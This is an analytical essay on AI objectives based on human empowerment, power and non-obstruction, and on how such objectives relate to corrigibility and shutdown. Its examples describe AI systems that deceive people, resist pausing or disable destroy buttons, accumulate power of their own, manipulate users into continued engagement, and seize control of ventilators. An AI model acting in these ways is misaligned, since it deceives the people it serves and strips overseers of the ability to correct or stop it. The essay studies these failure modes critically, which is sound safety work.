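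The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the objective and the assistant's abilities. Both extremes came from the assistant that could freeze her, with 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment maximisation.

A likely explanation is that freezing the bystander is more useful to an assistant that knows where the user is going than to one that maximises the user's empowerment. If the assistant knows the destination, it can freeze the bystander to keep her from moving into the user's path. An empowerment-maximising assistant is rewarded for the number of places the user could go, and moving a box usually adds more of those than freezing the bystander, because she still takes up a square when frozen.

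The 27% may also be low because the random reference assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too. If one in ten of its actions were a freeze lasting four steps, she would be frozen about a third of the time. A trained assistant that rarely froze her could occasionally block her with a box and still compare favorably with the random one.

These percentages come from generated layouts in which the user started where a few boxes could trap her and the bystander had a clear route to her own goal. The user therefore had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose, so the percentages don't estimate how often disempowerment would happen in a home or a hospital. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment can happen without a trapped user but requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway wide enough for only one person. They leave it to later work to test whether their findings extend beyond movement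 around a grid.

The percentages count layouts, so they don't indicate how much control each bystander lost. The estimates are also much lower than true empowerment. On an open floor with four possible moves, a person can end up on any of 16 squares after exactly three moves, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment. The estimator measures only the influence of her first move and has her move at random after that, so it gives her about 0.62 bits. Her score may therefore barely change when she loses access to a place that takes several deliberate moves to reach.

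### Four ways to lose control

In some layouts, an assistant with a body stood on the bystander's goal. She lost the whole reward, although this might barely lower her estimated empowerment, because the goal counts as one square like any other. In other layouts, the assistant closed off a passage with a box or its own body.

Freezing has the opposite effect on the two measures. A freeze lasts four steps and the estimate covers only the next three, so a frozen bystander ends up in the same place whatever move she tries, and she scores 0 bits. If the freeze then wears off and she walks on to her goal, she has lost only a little time.

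In other layouts, the bystander was already trapped and the assistant left her there. This counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that acts at random, which sometimes frees her by accident when it moves a box that is shutting her in.

### What a different reference assistant would change

Suppose a trapped bystander has 0 bits and would have 2 bits if she were free. For simplicity, count one moment near the end of each episode. The random assistant has freed her by then in three episodes out of ten, while the trained assistant never touches her boxes. Her measured disempowerment then depends on which assistant serves as the reference:

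| Reference assistant | Her average empowerment with it | Her measured disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Acts at random | 0.6 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Always frees her | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The trained assistant behaves in exactly the same way in all three rows.

Philosophers know this as the problem of distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles this by comparing Robin's wellbeing with a default level that depends on the context. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly,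 a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a large part of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action instead of a default level of wellbeing. On this definition, a passer-by with no duty of care does no harm by failing to treat a dying patient, because the default is to do nothing, but a doctor who fails to give the treatment clinical guidelines require causes harm, because the default is to treat.

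On either account, someone has to decide what the trapped bystander is entitled to expect. If a hospital robot's duties include keeping patients' way clear, it should be compared with an assistant that frees them; if not, the right comparison may be an assistant that leaves them alone. The random assistant fits neither case, because it helps by accident three times in ten and nobody is entitled to help of that kind.

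A related problem is that the random assistant always has a disempowerment score of zero, however many people it freezes, because it is the reference and its score is subtracted from itself. Beckers and colleagues make the same objection to measuring harm against a default action. A doctor who prescribes the standard medicine may set off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor has harmed the patient, but comparing the prescription with standard practice would show no harm.

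Using a switched-off assistant as the reference would avoid treating accidental help as an entitlement, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road. If the car did nothing, it would crash and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so a comparison with doing nothing would not penalise it for spilling the coffee while driving. In Disempower-Grid, an assistant switched off in a hallway would block it for the whole episode, so an assistant that blocked the hallway half the time would appear to be helping by comparison.

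Averages can hide harm, whichever reference is used. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it, who make up 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues therefore compare each actual outcome with what would have happened under the default action, and count only the cases in which the person ended up worse off. Bystander disempowerment doesn't count losses separately, so an assistant that frees the bystander in half of its episodes and traps her in the other half can score zero because the gains cancel the losses.

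### Giving the bystander a place in the objective

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's estimated empowerment as well as the user's:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}}^{U+B}(s)=\tilde{\mathcal{E}}^{U}(s)+\tilde{\mathcal{E}}^{B}(s)$$

They credit this joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), but that paper instead uses the influence of all the agents' combined actions on the next state. If the assistant's actions were included, that influence could be high even with both people locked in, because the assistant could still move everything around. Adding separate scores for the user and the bystander avoids this problem.

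The test used 110 versions of the hallway layout, separate from the random layouts above. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, but the keys and goals were in different places. For this test, a layout counted as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

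The empowerment objective ignores what either person wants, so moving a goal leaves the assistant with nearly the same problem. The 106 cases are therefore much weaker evidence than 106 unrelated layouts would be. The test does show that the bystander can lose out even when the people's goals don't conflict.

The joint objective largely solved the bystander's problem, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to fall short. They report that her empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but their appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise (48%) and 55 without. Compared with a random assistant, her empowerment was on average 2.08% higher in the layouts with a rise and 0.59% lower in the others, where the difference was not statistically significant. Because the second figure is an average, it doesn't rule out losses in particular layouts.

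Compared with an assistant that served only the user, the joint assistant significantly raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's. In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the joint assistant still helped the user.

The user's loss is puzzling, because in that layout the assistant could have freed her without blocking the hallway. The cause may be the assistant's estimates rather than a real conflict between the two people. The assistant was trading one person's short-range movement against the other's, while the user's reward depended on reaching a key and then a goal. Equal weights may also have been too crude. In the hallway, any positive weight on the bystander would in principle have made the assistant step aside, since the user lost nothing by it. Yang and colleagues report results only for equal weights.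 The next section discusses how to choose weights in a principled way.

They suggest that accepting a lower reward for the user to protect a bystander may fit society's values better, but they leave the question open. They also doubt that the joint objective would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), a conference abstract on the same work, gives a more optimistic account. It describes extensions that let an assistant "empower one person without harming another" and does not mention any loss to the user.

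### When a place is reachable only with someone else's help

Yang and colleagues argue that reachability, an older measure of side effects that doesn't rely on empowerment, can miss a loss of influence, because a state may remain reachable only through someone else's actions.

Suppose a bystander can walk down a hallway to any of eight rooms. The assistant pushes a box into the hallway, and only the assistant can move it. The assistant now decides whether she leaves and which room it takes her to. All eight rooms still count as reachable if the measure includes what everyone could do together. If moving the box takes two extra steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reachability of each room falls by only about 2%. The bystander's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0, because nothing she does affects where she ends up.

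However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment may not change when an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. In their example, a robot replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks at the end of the belt. The agent's empowerment could be the same as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the broken vase. In the hallway example, an assistant could lock the bystander out of the room with her medicine and open an empty one, and she would still have 3 bits of empowerment. Detecting both kinds of loss requires checking, for each outcome, whether she can still bring it about herself.

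## How should an AI weigh the power of many people?

Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's, so a gain for one can outweigh a loss for the other. Suppose each has 1 bit of empowerment, which is a choice between two options. Removing the bystander's only choice while raising the user to 2.1 bits would increase the total from 2 to 2.1, so the assistant would do it.

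In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an objective that rules out this trade. They rebuilt it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) from axioms, explicit conditions that they think any acceptable measure should meet. The objective starts with one person's chance of attaining one goal and builds up to a score for everyone's power over time.

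### One person's power

A goal here is a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which her box is finished. The robot never guesses which goal she actually has. It takes a long list of goals she might have and computes how well she would do if she pursued each one. Her goal-attainment capability for goal g in state s is

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

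where h is the person, s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor. This is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. With γ_h = 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps counts as 0.97, and one she has an even chance of reaching in three steps counts as 0.49.

The expectation depends on the robot's model of how she behaves when she pursues g, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects of other people. The axioms require, among other things, that capability depends only on the probabilities of what will happen and is zero only when she has no chance at all. Many formulas satisfy them, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

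Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The axioms require the measure of a person's power to treat all goals alike, ignore goals she can't reach, add up when she takes part in two unrelated activities, and favour reliable control. Together they force the logarithm and an exponent ζ greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

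A drawback of the reliability axiom is that it gives the robot a reason to make a person's easy goals easier at the expense of her hard ones, even though she may want a hard one. Suppose she has a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 30% chance of attaining another. The sum of the squared probabilities is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Making the easy goal certain and cutting the hard one to 20% raises the sum to 1.04.

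### How individual power differs from empowerment

In the room with four exits, a person who can reach any room she likes has 2 bits of both empowerment and individual power, if the list of goals contains just the four rooms and nothing is discounted. If the robot carries her to a random room half the time, her empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. She still reaches the room she chose five times in eight, so her individual power is log₂(4 × 5/8) = 1.32 bits with ζ = 1 and 0.64 bits with ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice with ζ = 1, individual power is never lower than empowerment if every outcome is a possible goal and she always picks the best action. If she makes mistakes, individual power can be lower.

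If a third party carries her to a random room every time, she has 0 bits of empowerment but, with ζ = 2, −2 bits of individual power. Heitzig and Potham like the symmetry between full control over k outcomes, which gives log₂ k bits, and pure chance, which gives −log₂ k. In general, however, they require the list of goals to cover every state, so the present state always counts as one attained goal and individual power can't fall below zero.

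Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a robot would choose differently depending on which of the two measures it maximised. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and the robot decides whether her controls affect those goals or a board of seven unrelated switches. Controlling the board gives her 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of attaining any goal, while the useful controls give her 3.70 bits and certain success at whichever goal she has. A robot maximising empowerment would give her the board. Even in randomly generated one-step worlds where every outcome was a possible goal, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with individual power averaged only 0.58.

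### Combining people, moments and risks

The power of everyone at one moment is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The inequality aversion ξ determines how much the people with the least power count. When ξ is close to zero, the formula ranks states by people's average power. When ξ is very large, it ranks them almost entirely by the power of whoever has least. This is similar to the worst-off version of considerate reinforcement learning, which uses the lowest expected reward instead of the lowest power.

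The axioms behind this formula require it to treat people alike and to count a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one as an improvement. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, since the purpose is to detect disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham also show that they could replace the axiom about transfers with one saying that some losses of power are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

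In the opening example with ξ = 1, the sum starts at ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. Taking away the bystander's only choice and raising the user to 2.1 bits would make the sum 1 + 0.23 and lower P to −0.30, so the robot leaves the bystander alone.

The long-term score combines P over all later moments and all the ways the future might go:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big],\qquad D=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}\,\gamma_r^{k}$$

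D adds up people's lack of power along one possible future, and the expectation averages over all possible futures. The robot's discount factor γ_r makes later power count for less, η penalises ups and downs over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore ups and downs or reward them, but Heitzig and Potham chose one that scores steady, predictable power higher. With all the parameters except the discount factors set to 1, a coin toss between 1 and 3 bits is worth 1.68 bits to the robot, less than the average of 2. Setting ρ to 1 also lets the robot compute the score one step at a time, working backwards from the end.

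Finally, the robot chooses its actions by

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)},\qquad Q_r(s,a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

The robot uses soft maximisation, which means it usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes takes another. With β_r = 5, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action worth one bit more than another. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might push those aspects to extremes. The drawback is that the robot will occasionally take an action it predicts will be harmful.

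### A person's last choice

Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each. The sum inside P is then (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If the robot takes one person's last bit, her term rises to 2⁰ = 1. The best it can do for the other k people is to make them so powerful that their terms shrink almost to nothing, so the new sum is always greater than 1. The loss is therefore impossible to make up whenever the old sum was at most 1:

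$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}\le 1,\quad\text{that is, when } k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With ξ = 1 this protects her against gains to one other person, and with ξ = 3 against gains to seven. A larger group can outweigh her loss if each member gains enough:

| Inequality aversion ξ | Largest group that can never outweigh her last bit | Gain that suffices with one person more | Gain that suffices with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
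| 1 | 1 | just over 1 bit each | 0.015 bits each |
| 2 | 3 | just over 1 bit each | 0.022 bits each |
| 3 | 7 | just over 1 bit each | 0.035 bits each |

Heitzig and Potham defend this strong aversion to inequality by citing minimal individual rights, an idea they take from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. Roughly, everyone should have at least some choices that other people's interests can't override. But unlike most rights of that kind, the protection here lapses when enough other people would benefit. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everybody else alive would require a ξ of about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful.

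The protection also assumes that the others each have at least 1 bit. If another person has none, then with ξ = 1 the robot gains by taking the first person's last bit, as long as this lifts the other person above 1 bit.

The last-bit result doesn't extend over time either. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and γ_r = 0.99. If the robot takes one person's last bit for a single step, the other person will have 2 bits from that step on. The sum is worse by 0.25 during that step and better by about 0.25 in each later step, so the gains exceed the loss after two more steps. A robot that maximises L would therefore make this trade, even though the last-bit result rules it out within a single moment.

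A different problem arises if the number of people can change. Everyone adds a positive term to the sum, so any newcomer who is not all-powerful lowers P. With ξ = 1, two adults with 10 bits each have a P of 9 bits. If they have a baby, who can't yet bring anything about, P falls to about zero. The robot would then have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into the problems of population ethics "in very large contexts", but this example has only three people.

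### How the robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham derived most of their predictions by solving small invented situations. Many of these predictions depend on the assumption that people make mistakes, which is not part of empowerment.

A robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot limits the menu, because a person facing a long menu is more likely to pick the wrong item. They model her as giving the item she wants a weight of e^β_h and every other item a weight of 1, where β_h measures how good she is at choosing. The best number of items is then

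$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 items. She picks the one she wants 53% of the time, and her individual power is 2.4 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for five items and 1.5 bits for a hundred. It's not obvious that she would prefer this menu to one with five items, from which she would pick correctly 83% of the time. The robot also needs a good estimate of β_h. If it thinks β_h is 5 when it is really 3, it will offer 147 items, and she will get what she wants 12% of the time.

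The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do task A or task B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she contradicts herself when the robot asks again, they start over. With γ_h = 0.99 and a robot whose objective includes only her present power, her capability for each task is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, it asked for two because the formula left out the delay in the round that succeeded.

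Commitments help her too, since she can plan better if she knows what the robot will do. Suppose there are two unlabelled buttons. If the robot secretly plans to do task A when she presses one and task B when she presses the other, she can only guess, and with ζ = 2 her individual power is −1 bit, counting only these two tasks. If the robot simply does A, her power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, she can choose either task, and her power is 1 bit if she always presses the right button. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with a single, perfectly rational person, a robot that maximises fully does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, provided that none of the person's possible goals is about the commitment itself.

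### Pausing and destroying the robot

The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person an extra option, but she loses the robot's help once she uses it. In Heitzig and Potham's main numerical example, she can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. (The 2026 paper defines these figures as individual power, which is in bits, but its formulas treat them as numbers of goals.)

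The pause result is easy to check for ξη = 1, when the robot tries to minimise the average of one divided by the number of goals. With the pause button disabled, that average is 1/100. With it enabled, she has 101 goals while the robot runs and 91 while it is paused. If p is the chance that the robot is paused at any step, and discounting is ignored, enabling the button is better when

$$\frac{1-p}{101}+\frac{p}{91}<\frac{1}{100},\quad\text{that is, when } p<\tfrac{1}{11}$$

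The destroy button is different because its effect is permanent. In a 2025 calculation, Heitzig and Potham assumed a 1% chance that the person would pause the robot at each step and a 0.1% chance that she would destroy it. The robot enabled the destroy button only if she could attain at least about 92 goals without the robot, compared with 100 with its help. In most cases it allowed a pause but disabled the destroy button.

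This is a worrying kind of obedience, because the robot is least willing to be paused when it thinks it is most useful. If it believes that she could attain only 50 goals without it, the limit on p falls from 9% to about 1%. A robot that greatly overestimates its usefulness would disable the pause button, even though people would badly need to stop it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, so that it doesn't make people depend on it. This assumption might also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working, but they do not work out that case.

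The robot protects people from themselves in the same way. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If she can otherwise attain 100 goals and γ_r = 0.99, the robot lets her have the pill only if she has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of taking it per step.

### Deception and unwanted power

Heitzig and Potham also found cases in which the robot would mislead people. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, the cooperator's chance is 1/3 and the other person is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person is therefore better off choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

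If both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other doesn't. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum the robot tries to minimize is 1 + 9 = 10. If the robot can make each person believe that the other won't cooperate, both will cooperate and the sum will fall to 3.56, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people expect of each other and what the robot expects of them. They are not sure that the deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power as the formula measures it. That defence assumes the formula is right, but the formula has no term for whether people's beliefs are true.

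The robot may also end up with more power than the people it serves. In another example, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that the person it serves can read. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. If each box contains ten switches, four of them readable, then after five boxes she controls 20 things and the robot controls 30. The objective doesn't penalise this imbalance, because it has no term for the robot's own power. The robot flips its own switches only if it must do so to open the next box. If some of the switches can destroy the world, the robot eventually stops opening boxes, because a soft maximiser might flip one by mistake.

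### Testing and criticism

The only experiment in either paper involved one robot and one simulated person, who was behind a locked door in a small gridworld. Every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn from the measure in a simple case, but opening the door helps with nearly any goal. With only one person, the experiment also couldn't test how the robot would weigh different people's power. The predictions about inequality, menus, commitments and pauses are therefore untested. Heitzig and Potham plan a further paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures.

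Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, note that a robot that maximises individual power can exploit the choice of goals on the list, a problem they leave to a companion paper. The list matters because every goal counts equally. If it contains sixteen colours for a person's walls but only one entry for leaving the building, a robot adds far more to her score by unlocking the paint cupboard than by unlocking the front door. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a hand-made list by counting every possible state as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely someone chooses to describe the world.

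A similar difficulty arises if the robot wrongly assumes that someone understands her options and so overestimates her power. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that neither empowerment nor individual power is known to be a safe objective by itself.

### Using the measure as a limit

Instead of maximising people's power, a robot could serve its user in the ordinary way and rule out any action that would reduce people's power in the long run. In the version that Heitzig and Potham write out, an action is permissible only if

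$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is the score that people would have if their power stayed at its present level forever.

They warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a flood is about to permanently block one of a person's four exits, and the robot can't prevent it. With ξ and η equal to 1, her term goes from 1/4 to 1/3 whatever the robot does, so every action breaks the rule, including doing nothing. The designers would then need a fallback rule. If that rule is to choose the action that loses the least power, the robot becomes a maximiser again until the emergency ends. Comparing each action with doing nothing would avoid the problem, because doing nothing would always be allowed, but the robot could then stand by during the flood.

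Heitzig and Potham also mention a fixed limit, under which long-term power must not fall below its starting level. This limit allows a robot to undo any improvement. For example, after raising a person's power from 2 bits to 5, it could later take the 3 bits back.

Both limits apply to the combined power of everyone. With ξ = 1, the robot could still take away one person's last remaining choice if a hundred others gained 0.015 bits each. Ruling that out would require a separate limit for each person.

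## Can an AI be required never to obstruct anyone's goals?

A robot with a separate limit on each person's power could still close off one of a person's goals if it made enough of her other goals easier. In 2020, Alex Turner, one of the designers of attainable utility preservation, proposed a stricter condition that protects each goal individually. An AI is non-obstructive if, for each goal in some set, people can do at least as well with the AI on as with it off.

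### One inequality for each goal

Turner's definition uses a function called pol, which takes a goal and returns what a person would do if she held it. If the goal P is to have blue walls, pol(P) is her plan for getting them painted. An AI with policy π_AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{AI})\quad\text{for every } P \text{ in } S$$

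Each side is how well she can expect to do on goal P if she follows her plan for P. Turner counts results over a limited period, such as a year, and would ignore tiny losses.

Suppose snow has half blocked the three roads out of a village. A woman who lives there has an even chance of getting to the library, the market or the clinic today, whichever she wants. A robot snowplough has two possible plans:

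| | Library | Market | Clinic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough off | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clears two roads and piles the snow on the third | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Clears one road and carts the snow away | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Judged by an averaged score, both plans are acceptable and equally good. Heitzig and Potham's individual power, with ζ = 2 and only these three goals on the list, is 1 bit for the plan that blocks the clinic and 0.58 bits for the plan that clears one road. Non-obstruction forbids the plan that blocks the clinic, because her chance of reaching it drops from 50% to zero and no improvement elsewhere can make up for that. It allows the plan that clears one road.

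Adding trivial goals to the list is less of a problem here than it is for individual power, because each goal still has its own inequality no matter how many others are on the list.

### Why Turner wants people to be able to correct the AI

The AI doesn't know the person's goal, so it has to satisfy all the inequalities with one policy. In Turner's illustration, a person who leaves the AI off can have either doughnuts or dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses the outcome, and it can also choose pancakes. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs anyone who would rather have had doughnuts or dogs. If it always chooses doughnuts, it obstructs anyone who would rather have had dogs, and vice versa. The AI can avoid this by leaving her some control, because what she does depends on her goal.

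Turner calls an AI corrigible if people can change its behaviour and it doesn't manipulate them. Whatever a person's goal is, she can then stop the AI when it starts working against that goal. An AI that manipulates her could still obstruct her goals. For example, if she asks it for advice on shoes and it manipulates her into buying blue ones whatever she originally wanted, it has obstructed most of her possible preferences about shoes.

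Turner treats correction as a strategy for achieving non-obstruction, but either is possible without the other. An AI that hid, replaced the energy it used and destroyed itself once people had built a better one would obstruct nobody, although nobody could correct it. Another AI might accept every correction but act so fast that corrections came too late to stop it obstructing people.

### What Carey and Everitt proved

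Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made the connection precise for the simplest kind of correction, shutting the AI down. In their model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown, the AI decides how to respond, and it either shuts down or carries on. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might manipulate a user into staying or open a new chat window after she has told it to stop.

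In this setting, an AI is non-obstructive if the following holds for every set of goals she might have, together with the way she would behave if she had them:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$$

U is how well things turn out for the human, and U_{S=0} is how well they would turn out if the AI shut down. An AI is obedient if a request to shut down always works, even when she would not normally make one. She is vigilant if she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, the expected value of U is lower than that of U_{S=0}. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI is obedient and ensures her vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her goals and behaviour that keeps her vigilant.

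One direction of the proof is intuitive. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop and an obedient AI stops, so she never does worse than if the AI were shut down. For the other direction, suppose the AI ignores one request in a thousand. For at least one of her possible goals, the harm from being ignored outweighs everything else the AI does for her. With that goal, she would be better off if the AI were shut down, so even rare disobedience violates the condition.

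An AI that always shuts down at the right time can still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user, works out what she really wants and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It stops whenever stopping is best for her. But if she just wants to be obeyed, she scores −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

Their version of non-obstruction also has a gap, because it compares carrying on with shutting down *after* the AI has acted. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's ventilators and removes the manual controls. Care gets slightly worse, for a score of −5, but switching the AI off now would score −100. Carrying on is better than shutting down, so the AI counts as non-obstructive. It would fail Turner's original test, since the score would have been 0 if nobody had ever turned it on. Carey and Everitt fix this by also requiring caution, which means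 shutting the AI down must not leave the person with a negative expected score. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which summarises these conditions, gives juggling dynamite as an example of incaution. An AI that is obedient and cautious and that ensures vigilance is certain to benefit the person on average, or at least not to harm her.

Designers cannot apply these conditions directly, because checking whether she is vigilant or the AI is cautious requires her true utility function. If they had that, they could simply tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her and using attainable utility preservation to encourage caution. Shutdown is also hard to define for an AI that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other programs. The guarantee covers only the person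 who can request the shutdown, so it benefits bystanders only if that person cares about them.

Later work has made correction easier to specify. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has an AI choose each action by the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goal without giving up any reward. The AI therefore gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method worked as intended in gridworlds and in language models given it in their prompts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to people first, followed by access to the off switch, truthfulness, limited side effects and finally the task. This ordering does not require a human utility function. With either method, the overseer still has to notice that something needs correcting.

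### What would she do if she wanted something else?

The result depends heavily on pol, because the condition concerns how a person would act under goals she may never have had. Suppose an AI replaces a thermostat with a console of two hundred settings, and the woman who lives there can no longer turn the heating on. The AI still passes if pol describes an expert, who could use the console to reach any temperature more precisely than before. An AI that overestimates people's competence can therefore satisfy every inequality and still leave them much worse off.

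Turner replies to this kind of objection that non-obstruction is a way of thinking about what people want from a corrigible AI, not a rule for an AI to calculate with. On this view, pol should describe what people would really do, mistakes included, even though nobody can compute it. That seems a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to require non-obstruction, because someone then has to supply the model of people's behaviour.

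An accurate pol causes a different problem. Suppose a woman is designing a house and doesn't yet know whether her mother will move in. Her current design scores 100 if she lives alone and 40 if her mother comes. The AI knows of a design that scores 99 and 95 in those cases, and she will use it if the AI shows it to her. But if she ends up living alone, she will have lost a point. Strict non-obstruction therefore requires the AI not to show her the design. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, such as requiring the AI to preserve 98% of what she could have attained for each goal. The AI could then show her the new design, but not one that scored 97 and 95.

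The underlying complaint is that the condition accepts only improvements that leave no goal worse off. If the margin is less than a point, it rejects a change that lowers one goal's score by a point and raises a hundred others by ten each. Turner agrees that non-obstruction is only a minimum and that an AI can do much better, most simply by giving people more power to pursue whatever they want. But the same rigidity protected the road to the clinic, so removing it would give up some of that protection.

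### Which goals, and compared with what?

Goals outside the set S get no protection. Turner uses this deliberately, so that an AI could obstruct anyone whose goal was torture and still be non-obstructive for everyone else. But if the designers forget to include the goal of reaching the clinic, the snowplough may bury the road to it. They can't solve this by including every conceivable goal, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches one on.

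The outcome with the AI off, which the inequality uses as its baseline, may itself be bad. If people who left this AI off would turn on another one that ruined everything, this AI would count as non-obstructive even if it did nearly as much damage. Turner considers that baseline unreasonable and suggests using what people could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month.

Losses can also build up across many AIs. Turner's example is a series of programs that maximise clicks on advertisements, each leaving people slightly less able to pursue other things. If each program reduces what people can attain by 1%, it passes a 98% test when compared with a world that already contains the earlier programs. After fifty of them, people can attain only about 61% of what they could at the start. Turner's remedy is to compare the result with the world before any of the programs existed, such as the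 early twenty-first century. This comparison is sensible for judging a whole industry, but it is less clear how to hold the fiftieth program responsible for what the first forty-nine did.

### When two people want the same thing

Turner's definition involves one human player. If an AI had to satisfy it for everybody, it could hardly do anything in a crowded place.

Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only workbench this afternoon, and each has a 50% chance of getting there first with the AI off. Raising one person's chance lowers the other's by the same amount, so an AI that may not lower either chance must leave both at 50%. Even telling Ana that the bench is free would obstruct Ben. If the AI had to preserve just 98% of each person's original chance, Ana's could still vary only between 49% and 51%.

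An action can violate the condition even when people's actual goals don't conflict, because the condition protects goals they *might* have. Helping Ana plant a tree obstructs Ben's possible goal of a sunny garden, even if he likes shade. The AI's designers also have to assume a goal for Ben when they check each of Ana's goals, since her chance of getting the bench depends on whether he wants it too.

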